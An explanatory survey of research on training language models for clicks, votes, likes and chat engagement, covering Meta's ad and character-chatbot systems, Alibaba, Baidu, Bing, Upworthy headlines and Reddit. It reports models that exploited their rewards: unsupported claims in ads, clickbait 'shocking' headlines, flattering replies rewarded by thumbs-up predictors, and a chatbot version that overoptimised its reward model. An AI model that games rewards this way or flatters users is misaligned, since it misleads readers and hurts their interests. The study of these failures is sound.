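Length is the number of tokens, and α (alpha) sets the price of each one. The best achievable model follows from the same argument as before, with the length charge subtracted from the reward:

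new probability ∝ original probability × exp((r − α × length) / β)

Each extra token multiplies a text's weight by exp(−α/β), so a longer text gains probability only if its extra words raise the score by more than α per token. If α were 0.01, a text 30 tokens longer would need to score 0.3 points higher to break even. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.3-point lead corresponds to a predicted 57% chance of beating the shorter text.

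PPO reliably raised the reward model's score, but even with the length penalty, the advertisements became repetitive or went off topic after a certain number of steps. The team had to pick a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, from before this happened. They monitored the run with a second reward model, trained on a different portion of the data, and had people compare a small number of texts.

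A second reward model can expose quirks that the first one learned from its particular sample, but it is less useful for finding errors present throughout the data. If exaggerated offers had won clicks in advertisers' past tests, both models would have learned to favour exaggeration. The human comparisons give some protection, though people who compare texts for quality may not notice a false claim about a product they don't know.

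### The ten-week test

Meta tested AdLlama from 16 February to 25 April 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly assigned 17,217 to AdLlama and 17,632 to the second imitation model. Together they created about 640,000 versions of advertisements. Jiang and colleagues counted clicks and impressions in Facebook's mobile feed for every direct-response advertisement (one seeking an immediate action, such as a purchase or sign-up) that these advertisers created during the test, even if the advertiser had ignored the model's suggestions.

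Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher in relative terms (about 3.3% rather than 3.1%, p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for the relative increase. The test is therefore decent evidence that AdLlama raised the click-through rate, but its estimate of the size of the increase is imprecise.

The 6.7% comes from a regression that adjusts for each advertiser's earlier CTR, industry, budget and several other characteristics. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative gain of 13%. Random assignment should balance these characteristics, and the researchers found no significant imbalance. But the unadjusted rate weights advertisers by their impressions, so a few very large advertisers can change it substantially. Meta chose the smaller, more cautious figure as its headline result.

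Advertisers using AdLlama also created more versions of their advertisements. They created an average of 19.9 versions each, against 16.8 with the imitation model, an increase of 18.5%, while the number of separate advertisements hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues infer that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better. The extra versions make the click result harder to interpret because they give Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from. Picking the best of several texts raises CTR even if the average text is no better. The 6.7% increase in CTR is the effect of giving an advertiser AdLlama, including any effect of the extra versions, so the wording alone may account for less.

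Advertisers chose which texts ran, so the test covers suggestions that a person had approved. A system that published the model's output directly might do worse. The reward model did not account for this choice, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future version could weight CTR by the probability that an advertiser would select the text. They also point out that AdLlama learned from a single batch of old, human-written advertisements and did not learn from the results of its own advertisements.

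The test compared AdLlama with another language model, so it cannot show whether AdLlama's text outperforms what advertisers write themselves. It also did not measure purchases, the accuracy of the advertisements, or whether readers were glad they had clicked.

### Cleaner labels from the same clicks

Meta dealt with noise mainly by using millions of pairs. Others have tried to identify reliable labels. For *CREATER*, an earlier system for Alibaba's advertisements, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2022) took many customer reviews, had professional editors write two texts for each, and tested the texts against each other online. The researchers kept only the 43,985 pairs with a statistically significant difference in CTR. The language model then learned to tell the winning texts from the losing ones, without a separate reward model.

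Chen and colleagues kept the doubtful pairs but gave them less weight. They generated five titles for each of 200,000 products and showed them alongside the human-written title for two weeks, using 5% of the platform's traffic. A duplicate group of users saw the same titles in the same proportions. A pair got full weight in training if the generated title beat the human one in both groups, and half weight if the two groups' results disagreed.

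The earlier example shows why a duplicate group helps. If the better text comes out ahead 71% of the time in each group, the order is right in both groups in about 50% of cases and wrong in both in about 9%. When the groups agree, the label is correct about 85% of the time. When they disagree, the two results cancel out and the pair carries no information, so even half weight seems too high.

They trained the model with DPO on 500,000 of these pairs and tested it on a million new products. Plain DPO raised CTR by 3.48% over the human titles. Weighting pairs by reliability increased the gain to 3.79%, and also weighting them by the size of the lead raised it to 4.76%.

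The method needed good candidate titles as well as good labels. When Chen and colleagues drew more titles at random from the untuned model, the share that beat the human title fell from 41.0% to 25.9%. Prompting the model to imitate a different successful title each time kept the share near 50%.

### Gains that companies would not publish

An advertising platform cannot use some of the texts that earn clicks and conversions. In *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to write advertisements for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. When the reward depended on clicks, with no penalty for unsupported claims, almost every advertisement contained words like "official" and "free", and 84% to 89% broke the team's rules on such claims. Adding the penalty reduced violations to below 5%.

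The penalty also removed most of the apparent improvement. Without search queries as input, the predicted click rate was 0.290 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.357 after training with the unpenalised reward and 0.312 with the penalised one, so about a third of the gain remained. With search queries, about a quarter remained.

A system at the Chinese search company Baidu shows the same trade-off with a different signal. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with GRPO to raise the predicted share of impressions that lead to both a click and a conversion, such as a purchase, which is closer to what advertisers pay for. A separate model predicts this rate, and other rewards cover length, format, variety, relevance, correctness and compliance with advertising rules. The researchers added the rewards in stages and compared the models after 150 training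 steps.

| Rewards used | Predicted click-and-conversion rate | Variety score | Relevance, correctness and compliance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Plus predicted conversion | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Plus variety | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Plus relevance, correctness and compliance | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with some penalties on individual tokens | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

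Rewarding conversion more than tripled the predicted rate, but the advertisements became repetitive and less sound. The complete system, shown in the last row, applies the penalties for overused phrases and forbidden words to the tokens responsible instead of spreading them over the whole text, which recovered a little of the lost rate. It still kept less than a quarter of the predicted gain. Some of the lost gain may not have been real, because the rates are a model's predictions for texts unlike those it learned from.

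The constraints improved the text by Baidu's own standards. About 94% of the complete system's advertisements passed the company's automatic compliance check, compared with 73% for the old production model. In 300 comparisons with the fine-tuned Qwen3, human judges preferred the complete system's text in 49% and the fine-tuned model's in 9%, and rated the rest equal.

Several published examples concern health, where a good conversion rate does not guarantee a good outcome for the reader. For a search about correcting short-sightedness, the new advertisement urges parents to "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction". The older one recommended a home method for 15 minutes a day. The compliance check and the conversion rate do not measure which advertisement was better for the child.

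AdLlama's objective contains no comparable penalty for unsupported claims. The KL penalty keeps its writing close to the imitation model's, and advertisers have to catch any unsupported claims that remain. This may work for a business that knows its own products, but the business also benefits from the clicks.

### Comparing the online results

The systems report gains from about 1% to 45%, over very different baselines.

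| System | What it wrote | Compared with | Online result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues, Meta | Facebook advertisements | Imitation model | CTR +6.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, Baidu | Search advertisements | Old production model | Click-and-conversion rate +9.19% |
| Chen and colleagues, Alibaba | Product titles | Human-written titles | CTR +4.76% in the trial, +1.11% on full traffic |
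| Wei and colleagues, Alibaba | News-feed advertisements | Advertisers' own texts | CTR +6.9%, cost per click −6.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, Microsoft | Search advertisements | Existing automatic system | Clicks per results page +1.31%, revenue +1.68% |
| Lee and colleagues, Meta | Promotional emails | Best of 10 human texts | Open rate of the best machine text +45.1% |

Baidu's 9.19% gain includes the benefit of a newer language model. The same Qwen3 model with only supervised fine-tuning gained 5.25% over the old system, so reinforcement learning and its extra rewards added about 3.7% on top of that (1.0919 / 1.0525). The comparison between the two Qwen3 versions is the closest match to Meta's, and the 3.7% gain lies well inside the confidence interval for AdLlama.

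Outperforming another model can be much easier than outperforming people. In Chen and colleagues' trial, titles from a language model with a simple prompt and no further training had a CTR 9.83% below that of human titles. Imitating one successful title per product nearly closed the gap, and only training on the click results put the model clearly ahead. Meta's imitation model may have started closer to human performance because it had learned from curated rewrites, but the AdLlama test doesn't show whether it did.

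The two Alibaba systems beat human-written text, but for product titles the advantage shrank from 4.76% in a two-week trial to 1.11% across the platform, where revenue per thousand impressions rose by 1.02%. That is still a lot of money on a site that large, but it is a much smaller change in how people respond to the words.

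## Headlines and posts trained on public engagement records

Meta and Alibaba could train on clicks because they run the platforms that count them. Outsiders have to use public engagement records, mainly clicks on headlines, votes on Reddit comments and likes on tweets. Most studies of these records predict which text will get more engagement. Fewer train a model to write, and those have mostly tested its output with benchmarks, judge models or recruited evaluators instead of a live audience.

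### What outsiders can train on

The best public source is the Upworthy Research Archive. Editors at Upworthy, an American website known for viral headlines, wrote several headlines or picked several images for each article, and the site showed each visitor one version at random. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) counts 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. Excluding the tests that varied the image leaves 17,681 tests of 77,245 headlines. In one, "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 impressions, while a headline about Yoko Ono and fracking for the same article got 34 from 2,734.

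Part of the archive is faulty. *TEA-Time* (2026) explains that between June 2013 and January 2014 a caching error served one version at a time instead of picking one for each visitor. The archive's maintainers published a correction in 2024 and estimate that the error affected about 22% of the tests. Careful studies now exclude that period.

Reddit's up and down votes on comments provide a much larger record. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used 133 million pairs to train DialogRPT, a set of GPT-2-based models that rank possible replies by the votes and responses they are likely to get. The smaller Stanford Human Preferences dataset has about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities.

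Singh, Singla and colleagues, most of them at Adobe, studied likes in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). They collected 180 million tweets from company accounts before Twitter closed its programming interface in January 2023. Because companies often post the same message in different words, the researchers were able to find 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets, posted by the same account within 45 days, in which one tweet got clearly more likes.

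### Why votes and likes mislead

An early comment has more time to collect votes, and a post from an account with a million followers starts with a bigger audience. Ranking algorithms then show popular posts to more people, so an early lead tends to grow.

Luck alone can produce very large gaps in votes. Suppose two equally good comments start with one vote each, and each new vote goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the votes so far. After many votes, the first comment's share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. One comment therefore gets at least twice as many votes as the other about 67% of the time, and at least ten times as many 18% of the time. Existing votes influence real readers less than this, but a big difference in votes is still weak evidence of better wording. Discarding pairs with similar vote counts helps with random noise in click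 counts, but not with this problem.

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) showed on several real datasets that a model tuned directly on observed outcomes can learn spurious correlations. Loghmani subtracts the effect of known confounders from the reward before training, which recovered more of the true causes in simulations. This only works for confounders that someone has identified and recorded, and nobody records the early luck that can affect a post's engagement.

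Pairing texts removes some confounders without having to measure them. The Stanford dataset keeps a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later, so extra time cannot explain its higher score. Two tweets from the same account have roughly the same followers. Singh and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the time separating two tweets and the difference in their likes, so they did not correct for time. Their finding addresses slow changes such as a growing audience, but not the hour of posting or early luck. Images are also a confounder. Only about 27% of the pairs have no image in either tweet, and in many of the others, the tweet with more likes may have had the better photo.

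Random assignment deals with all of these problems at once, as long as it works. Upworthy gave every version of a headline the same chance of reaching each visitor, so a headline that did well early by chance was not shown to more people. The counts are still subject to chance, as with Meta's matched advertisements. The editors also tested only headlines they thought promising, so a model can learn little about bad ones from the archive.

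### Predicting the winning headline

Ye and colleagues measured how often models picked the headline with the highest click-through rate in a test. The tests had 4.37 headlines on average, so random guessing would succeed a little more than 23% of the time. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, and GPT-4 was right about 38% of the time. Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned on the archive, reached 46.86%. A linear regression on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) did almost as well, at 46.28%.

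These predictions are too unreliable to replace experiments, so Ye and colleagues used them as starting estimates for experiments. Their system, LOLA, treats each predicted click rate as if it had been measured on earlier impressions. For example, if the model predicts 1.2% for a headline, LOLA might count that as 1,000 impressions with 12 clicks. If the first 1,000 real impressions bring 8 clicks, the estimate becomes 20/2,000, or 1.0%. After 10,000 real impressions with 80 clicks, it is 92/11,000, or 0.84%, and the original prediction has little effect on it.

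LOLA chooses among existing headlines rather than writing new ones. It shows each new reader the headline with the highest plausible click-through rate given the evidence so far. A headline with few impressions has a wide range of plausible rates, so LOLA keeps trying it until there is enough data to rule it out. In simulations on the archive, LOLA got 8% to 9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test when traffic was low and 4% to 5% more when it was high.

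Prediction seems to have improved greatly since then. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on Upworthy tests from before October 2014 and tested it on 2,892 pairs of later headlines. The model picked the winner 53.7% of the time when they asked it, before training, which headline it would click, and 86.5% of the time after training. A trained model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2%, compared with 72.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger model that they only prompted.

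The 86.5% is much higher than LOLA's 47% or the 57% of Meta's reward model, largely because the question is easier. Jung and An used only the pair with the clearest difference from each test, and only if that difference was statistically significant. With 3,500 impressions per headline and a click-through rate around 1.5%, both typical for the archive, a difference must be nearly 0.6 percentage points to be significant, for example 1.2% against 1.8%. The same kinds of trained model picked the best headline in a whole test 46% to 47% of the time, almost exactly LOLA's result, though on a different split of the archive.

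Training on behaviour also helps less when the text has less effect on engagement. Jung and An repeated the comparison on short videos, using titles and descriptions of a few frames to predict which videos had a high ratio of likes to views. On 200 new videos, the trained model was right 78% of the time, compared with 58% for a prompted Claude Sonnet 5.5. For clicks on news articles, the two models did about equally well once both were given the reader's previous clicks. For time spent watching videos, the trained model was right only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

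### Which headlines win

*Negativity drives online news consumption* analysed the words in Upworthy's headlines and found that negative words raised clicks. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, the effect appeared whatever the story was about. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that people also post links to negative articles more often. Jung and An cite a 2026 analysis by Peters and colleagues in which numerals raised Upworthy's click-through rate by 5.2%.

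In Jung and An's test pairs, headlines with a question mark lost more often than those without (a correlation of −0.174 with winning). In one pair about the same article, "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" had a click-through rate of 0.27%, while "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had 1.20%. The untrained Qwen3 tended to favour questions, and Opus 5.5 marked them down less than half as much as readers did. Training Qwen3 on clicks corrected its preference for questions.

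*The Language That Drives Engagement* used headline experiments to test wording cues from earlier research and industry advice. The cues did affect clicks, but the advice was not always right about whether they helped or hurt. The main reason to train on outcomes is that plausible advice about headlines, whether from people or prompted models, is sometimes wrong.

### Training a model to write

Singh and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Vicuna-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on three million tweets. The model learned to predict a tweet's likes from its text, account and date, and to write a tweet for a given account that would earn a stated number of likes. It also learned to rewrite the less liked tweet of a pair as the more liked one. It picked the more liked tweet in 77% of pairs from companies that were not in its fine-tuning data, compared with 62% for GPT-4o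 with ten examples in its prompt.

To judge the writing, the researchers trained another 13-billion-parameter model, called the Oracle, on all the data, including the test tweets. They used the Oracle's comparisons of tweets from different sources to give each source an Elo rating, which is a Bradley–Terry score on the scale used in chess. The last column converts these ratings into win probabilities.

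| Source of the tweet | Average rating | Chance that the tuned model's tweet beats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More liked human tweet | 1,357 | 42% |
| Tuned 13-billion-parameter model | 1,299 | – |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 1,251 | 57% |
| Less liked human tweet | 979 | 86% |

The Oracle's scores are questionable because it was trained on the same tweets, with the same method, as the model it scored, so it probably shares that model's errors about what people like. Even with the test tweets in its training data, it picked the more liked tweet only about 82% of the time. Nobody posted the new tweets to see how many likes they would get. More than 20,000 users of a company's caption-writing tool did vote, but the study used their votes to test whether models could predict reactions. Likes are also an odd measure of persuasiveness, the study's stated subject, since people mostly like things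 they already agree with.

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on Reddit votes. They took about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities and labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of its parent's, which partly adjusts for the size of the community. A reward model with a billion parameters predicted this label correctly 70.8% of the time. They then used PPO to tune several open models on about 100,000 prompts from either Reddit or a clean set of ordinary chats.

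Every model improved slightly on a test of recognising humour, but the best scored only 0.535, where guessing would score about 0.5. The settings probably explain part of why the gains were small. The reward was a probability between 0 and 1, and β was 0.5. In the formula for the best achievable model, the weight of the highest-scoring text relative to the lowest-scoring one can therefore increase by a factor of at most exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4.

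Even this mild training made the models less factual in every condition. Training with clean chats as prompts generally reduced toxicity, while training with Reddit conversations raised it about as often as it lowered it. Because factuality fell with both sets of prompts, Scott and Roberts attribute the loss to the reward itself. Reddit users evidently don't favor accuracy enough in their votes for a model trained on those votes to stay as factual as it was.

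They also built a reward model that was given details such as the community and the time of posting. It predicted votes better but produced a worse language model, probably because a model can predict well from facts unrelated to wording, which is also why Meta used matched pairs. An ordinary chat also has no community or posting time for the reward model to use.

### Headlines that all say "shocking"

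The Upworthy tests avoid most of this confounding, but training on them has produced clickbait. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that training a model with direct preference optimisation on 23,437 tested headlines raised the share of its headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, a talk on what appears to be the same project, Sudhir (2026) reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common and that rarer words disappeared.

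Headlines with the word "shocking" may have won some tests, but each randomized test compared one headline with a few others on a site where most headlines did not use the word. A trained model changes all the headlines at once. The tests cannot show how readers would respond if nearly half of them used "shocking", though the novelty would presumably wear off.

The proposed remedy is to give the model explanations along with the results. A language model processes small batches of headline pairs and generates possible reasons why the winners won, such as focusing on a person or leaving a gap in what the reader knew. The researchers test whether each explanation improves the generated headlines across the training data, search for the best combination, and include that list in the headline model's prompt during training. Xie and colleagues similarly turned 70 preference pairs into written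 criteria, but here the explanations guide the model that writes the headlines instead of the judge.

Human evaluators preferred the guided model's headlines 38% of the time and the ordinary tuned model's 31.5% of the time, and chose neither in the remaining cases. The guided model also used less clickbait and a wider vocabulary, and its advantage was largest when training data were scarce. But the evaluators only stated their preferences, and people may click on clickbait even if they dislike it, so a live test could favor the ordinary tuned model.

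Other attempts are more preliminary. *LLUMI* (2026) trains a model to write supportive replies to people in Reddit's mental health communities, first on votes and then on human evaluations. The second stage makes sense because a popular reply to someone in distress is not necessarily a good one. *RLNVR* (2025) reports that tuning a model to write social media posts raised its "engagement quality" from 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5. However, it tested only six prompts and describes the improvement as not statistically validated.

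| Study | Public record | What the model does | How the researchers tested it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ye and colleagues | Upworthy clicks | Predicts clicks and allocates readers | Simulation on the archive |
| Jung and An | Upworthy clicks and three other datasets | Predicts the winner | Later headlines and new items |
| Gao, Zhang and colleagues | Reddit votes and replies | Ranks replies | Reddit feedback and human judgements |
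| Singh and colleagues | Likes on company tweets | Predicts likes and writes tweets | Actual likes for prediction, a judge model for writing |
| Scott and Roberts | Reddit votes | Writes chat replies | Automatic benchmarks |
| *From What Works to Why It Works* | Upworthy clicks | Writes headlines | Human evaluators |

### Feasibility and misuse

Training these models no longer takes much computing power. Jung and An trained each of their main headline models on one Apple M5 Max computer in 43 to 79 minutes, and all of Scott and Roberts's experiments took 20 hours on a data-centre chip. Singh and colleagues argue that laws which single out AI models by how much computation their training used, such as the EU's AI Act, will therefore miss small models trained to persuade. The Oracle limits their own evidence for this, but not the evidence that training takes little computation.

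Good public engagement data are hard to get. Upworthy's tests are more than a decade old and come from one publisher, whose readers arrived mostly through social media. Twitter has closed its data interface. Someone without a platform can use these records to learn what attracted those audiences but, unlike Meta or Alibaba, has no new engagement data to show when the tuned text has stopped working.

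None of these studies documents an influence operation that trained a model on clicks, votes or likes. Singh and colleagues warn that persuasive models could spread misinformation and shape political opinions, but the disinformation campaign they cite, run by Russia's Internet Research Agency from 2015 to 2017, predates such models. An operation that prompts a chatbot to write its posts would not count either, because prompting does not train the model on readers' responses.

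If AI companies' threat reports didn't mention this kind of training, that would be weak evidence that nobody has done it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can observe how people use their services, but a group can download an open model and tune it on its own computer without using those services.

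## Engagement in Meta's character chatbots

A company that runs a chatbot can see how people respond to every reply, which outsiders training on old headlines can't do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used this advantage on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where users can chat with characters they create by choosing a name, traits and instructions. A language model writes the characters' replies. Meta trained 15 versions of that model between early 2024 and spring 2025, with engagement as the stated goal. It tested the first seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards.

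### Chai's experiment with longer chats

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, had tried a simpler method three years earlier. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with n = 4 in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They generated the candidate replies with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. The reward model was much smaller and based on GPT-2.

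The labels came from users' behavior in the chats, so they needed no separate annotation. If a user left after the tenth reply, the first nine counted as engaging and the tenth did not. Another label recorded whether the user had pressed the button to get a different reply. With 12 million labelled replies, rewarding continuation made conversations 51% longer on average, and rewarding replies that users kept made them 21% longer. The abstract gives a gain of "up to 70%", which is more than the results section reports for any reward model on its own. Ten times as much data added 11.4 percentage points to the gain, while a reward model ten times as large added 5.0.

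Irvine and colleagues also followed new users for thirty days, with at least 10,000 in each group, and counted how many still used the app at the end.

| Behaviour the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User continues the chat | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

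The reward that lengthened conversations most had the lowest user retention. The reported errors on retention are about 4.5 points each, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain, but conversation length was clearly a poor predictor of whether people returned. The experiment did not measure whether longer chats or more frequent visits were good for users.

### Breadth and depth

Meta measures engagement in two ways. Engagement breadth is the average share of days in the test on which a user was active, counting everyone assigned to a given version. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Nie and colleagues define both in general terms ("evaluation periods" and an "aggregate engagement measure"), but an appendix gives daily participation and the number of messages sent as examples.

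breadth = average over all users of (active days / days in the test)

depth = total activity / number of users with any activity

Suppose four users take part in a seven-day test. They are active on 7, 2, 1 and 0 days and send 90, 20, 10 and 0 messages. Breadth is 10 active days out of a possible 28, or 36%, and depth is 120 messages divided by 3 active users, or 40. If a new version drives away the user who sent 10 messages, breadth falls to 32% but depth rises to 55. If it instead leads the fourth user to send 4 messages on one day, breadth rises to 39% but depth falls to 31. Depth can therefore improve because casual users leave, so it is safest to read the two numbers together.

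In each A/B test, Meta typically gave the new version to a random 10% of traffic and the current version to another 10%, then compared the two groups over a week. It reported the relative difference, so a 5% lift in depth means 42 messages instead of 40.

### One cycle of training

Each cycle begins with recent chats. Meta removes those that fail its privacy and safety filters, discards near-duplicates and adjusts the mix. For example, at least 10% of the sample must be first turns, and no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations.

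Annotators then read a character's description and the chat so far, compare two possible replies, and choose the more engaging one. Some work from finished chats, and others talk to the character themselves and judge each turn. They also flag needless refusals and formulaic phrases, and rewrite poor replies. Meta filters the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis to keep the reward model from relying on such surface features.

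Meta trains two reward models on these preferences, both starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One scores a single reply, and the other compares two replies. Only the first is used in reinforcement learning, but both help evaluate the result.

For rejection sampling, the team picks a suitable language model for each logged chat and keeps the best reply only if its score passes a threshold. These models include 405-billion-parameter ones that Meta trains the same way but does not deploy. The team then uses supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 70B on the selected replies, safety examples and some of Llama's original training data. A short round of direct preference optimisation corrects urgent safety and style problems.

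The last training step is reinforcement learning with GRPO. It optimises only the next reply in a fixed chat history, so it does not directly train the model to steer a conversation over many turns. The team then checks the candidate models on benchmarks, reward-model scores and a list of known faults, and enters the best one in the A/B test.

Recent data made training more effective. In one A/B test, reinforcement learning on chats from the latest version gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training the same starting model on chats from older versions. The reward model also lost accuracy quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 72.5% of September's pairs from finished chats, but only 57.2% of October's. For pairs from live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. Retraining restored the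 accuracy each time.

Even before the launch, the reward model gave new versions higher win rates than human judges did. From version 2 to version 7, it scored the new version's reply above its predecessor's 54% to 58% of the time, while human judges preferred the new version 50% to 53% of the time. Noise in the human choices would explain some of this gap, since it pulls win rates towards 50%.

### Eight public tests

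The table gives the A/B results with approximate 95% intervals. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, first on chats from Meta's internal testing and then on chats from the public.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal chats | Win rate, user chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 49.7% | 52.2% |
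| 9 (September) | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 (November) | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 (March) | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 50.3% | 55.7% |

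Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The count of seven applies to each measure separately. Six versions improved on both, because version 8 fell in breadth and version 12 fell in depth. Both gains were statistically significant in four of those six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14).

Some of the gains had little to do with the text. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as version 9 gained in total. Version 10 could also send pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main source of its 2.1% gain. If version 13 was compared with version 12, as the paper implies, part of its 19.4% gain in depth made up for version 12's 2.9% loss, and depth was about 16% higher than in version 11 (1.194 × 0.971 = 1.159).

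If all eight lifts had lasted, they would compound to increases of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. A seven-day test cannot show that they lasted, since people may chat more with a new version simply because it is new. Chai's thirty-day test was better designed in this respect. Meta's overall engagement rose over the period, but Nie and colleagues say that model updates were not the only cause.

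### Version 12

Version 12 is a case of overoptimisation in a live product. On public chats, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than version 11's in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest win rate of any version. But users sent slightly less, with depth down 2.9% and breadth flat. On internal chats, the win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that suited the public chats used to train the reward model, and that the reward model's scores for such replies were unreliable.

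They also describe a sharp rise in emoji use at versions 11 and 12, which they corrected by changing the annotation guidelines and the data. The appendix does not show this rise. There, 15.9% of version 11's replies and 16.7% of version 12's contained an emoji, compared with 20.2% of version 10's. Perhaps the replies with emojis contained more of them, or the rise appeared in a different set of chats.

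The reward model may not have been the only cause of the emojis. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the chat histories, whose style the model imitates and then exaggerates. They now clean the training chats as well as checking the reward.

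After version 12, the team set a ceiling of 65% on the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and treated a large gap between the internal and public rates as a warning. The ceiling limits how far each version can move, much like stopping a training run early, but it doesn't limit the total movement across versions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate means a lead of 0.41 points. Eight such steps would add up to 3.2 points, or a 96% win rate over the starting version, if scores stayed comparable throughout. Meta can keep taking these steps because it collects new judgements and retrains the reward model between versions.

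The evidence for setting the limit at 65% is weak. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but their appendix gives version 14 a win rate of 68.1% on public chats, and that version had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also did well, with a win rate of 66.5%. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes the failed version more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and no more than 6 for the others. But only one version clearly failed, so either rule could fit by coincidence.

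### Why annotators' preferences became the main reward

Meta had millions of behavioural signals and trained separate models to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, react with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart, or write feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed fairly well with the annotator-based reward model. But Nie and colleagues decided against using them as targets for reinforcement learning, because the predictions depended on things other than the quality of the reply.

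One problem is delayed feedback. When a request is vague, a good reply may ask what the user wants, but users seldom give a thumbs-up until they get the answer that follows. A model trained on thumbs-up therefore learns to score a long answer above a short clarifying question, even when the question makes the later answer useful.

Another bias arises because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and good wishes. The predictor therefore gives high scores to flattery and farewells. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

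A model that predicts thumbs-ups can also rely on the topic of a chat instead of the quality of the reply. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 6% of replies in romantic role-play and 2% of replies in chats about making images. The model can then predict fairly well from the kind of chat alone. But if it does, it gives a good and a bad reply in the same conversation the same score, unless one sounds more like romantic role-play. Reinforcement learning would then push the chatbot towards replies that sound like it. Meta's advertising team had avoided a similar shortcut by pairing texts for the same advertisement.

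Finally, the predictors relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns. A user who was already happy is likely to stay and give a thumbs-up whatever the next reply contains.

Annotators avoid most of these problems because they compare two replies at the same point in the same chat, but their judgements are noisy too. When three annotators judged each pair, training barely changed how often the reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator (59.0% before, 58.9% to 60.2% after), but it raised agreement with unanimous judgements from 66.8% to about 71%. Because the annotators are not the users, they can only choose the reply that looks more engaging, and the A/B test is needed to show whether users find it more engaging.

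Behaviour still plays a smaller role in rejection sampling, where predictions of whether a user will continue or give a thumbs-up help to rank candidate replies. This is less risky because rejection sampling chooses from a limited number of candidates, whereas reinforcement learning can keep searching for replies that exploit a predictor's errors. However, the behavioural predictions would not have revealed the failure of version 12, because their scores kept rising from version 7 through version 12.

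### What else changed in the replies

Most users would welcome several of the changes before and just after the launch. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and the share that sounded preachy fell from 27% in version 3 to 19% in version 6. In conversations designed to test whether characters followed their instructions, violations dropped from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The appendix stops reporting these measures at about that point, so little can be learned from them about the effect of the later engagement gains.

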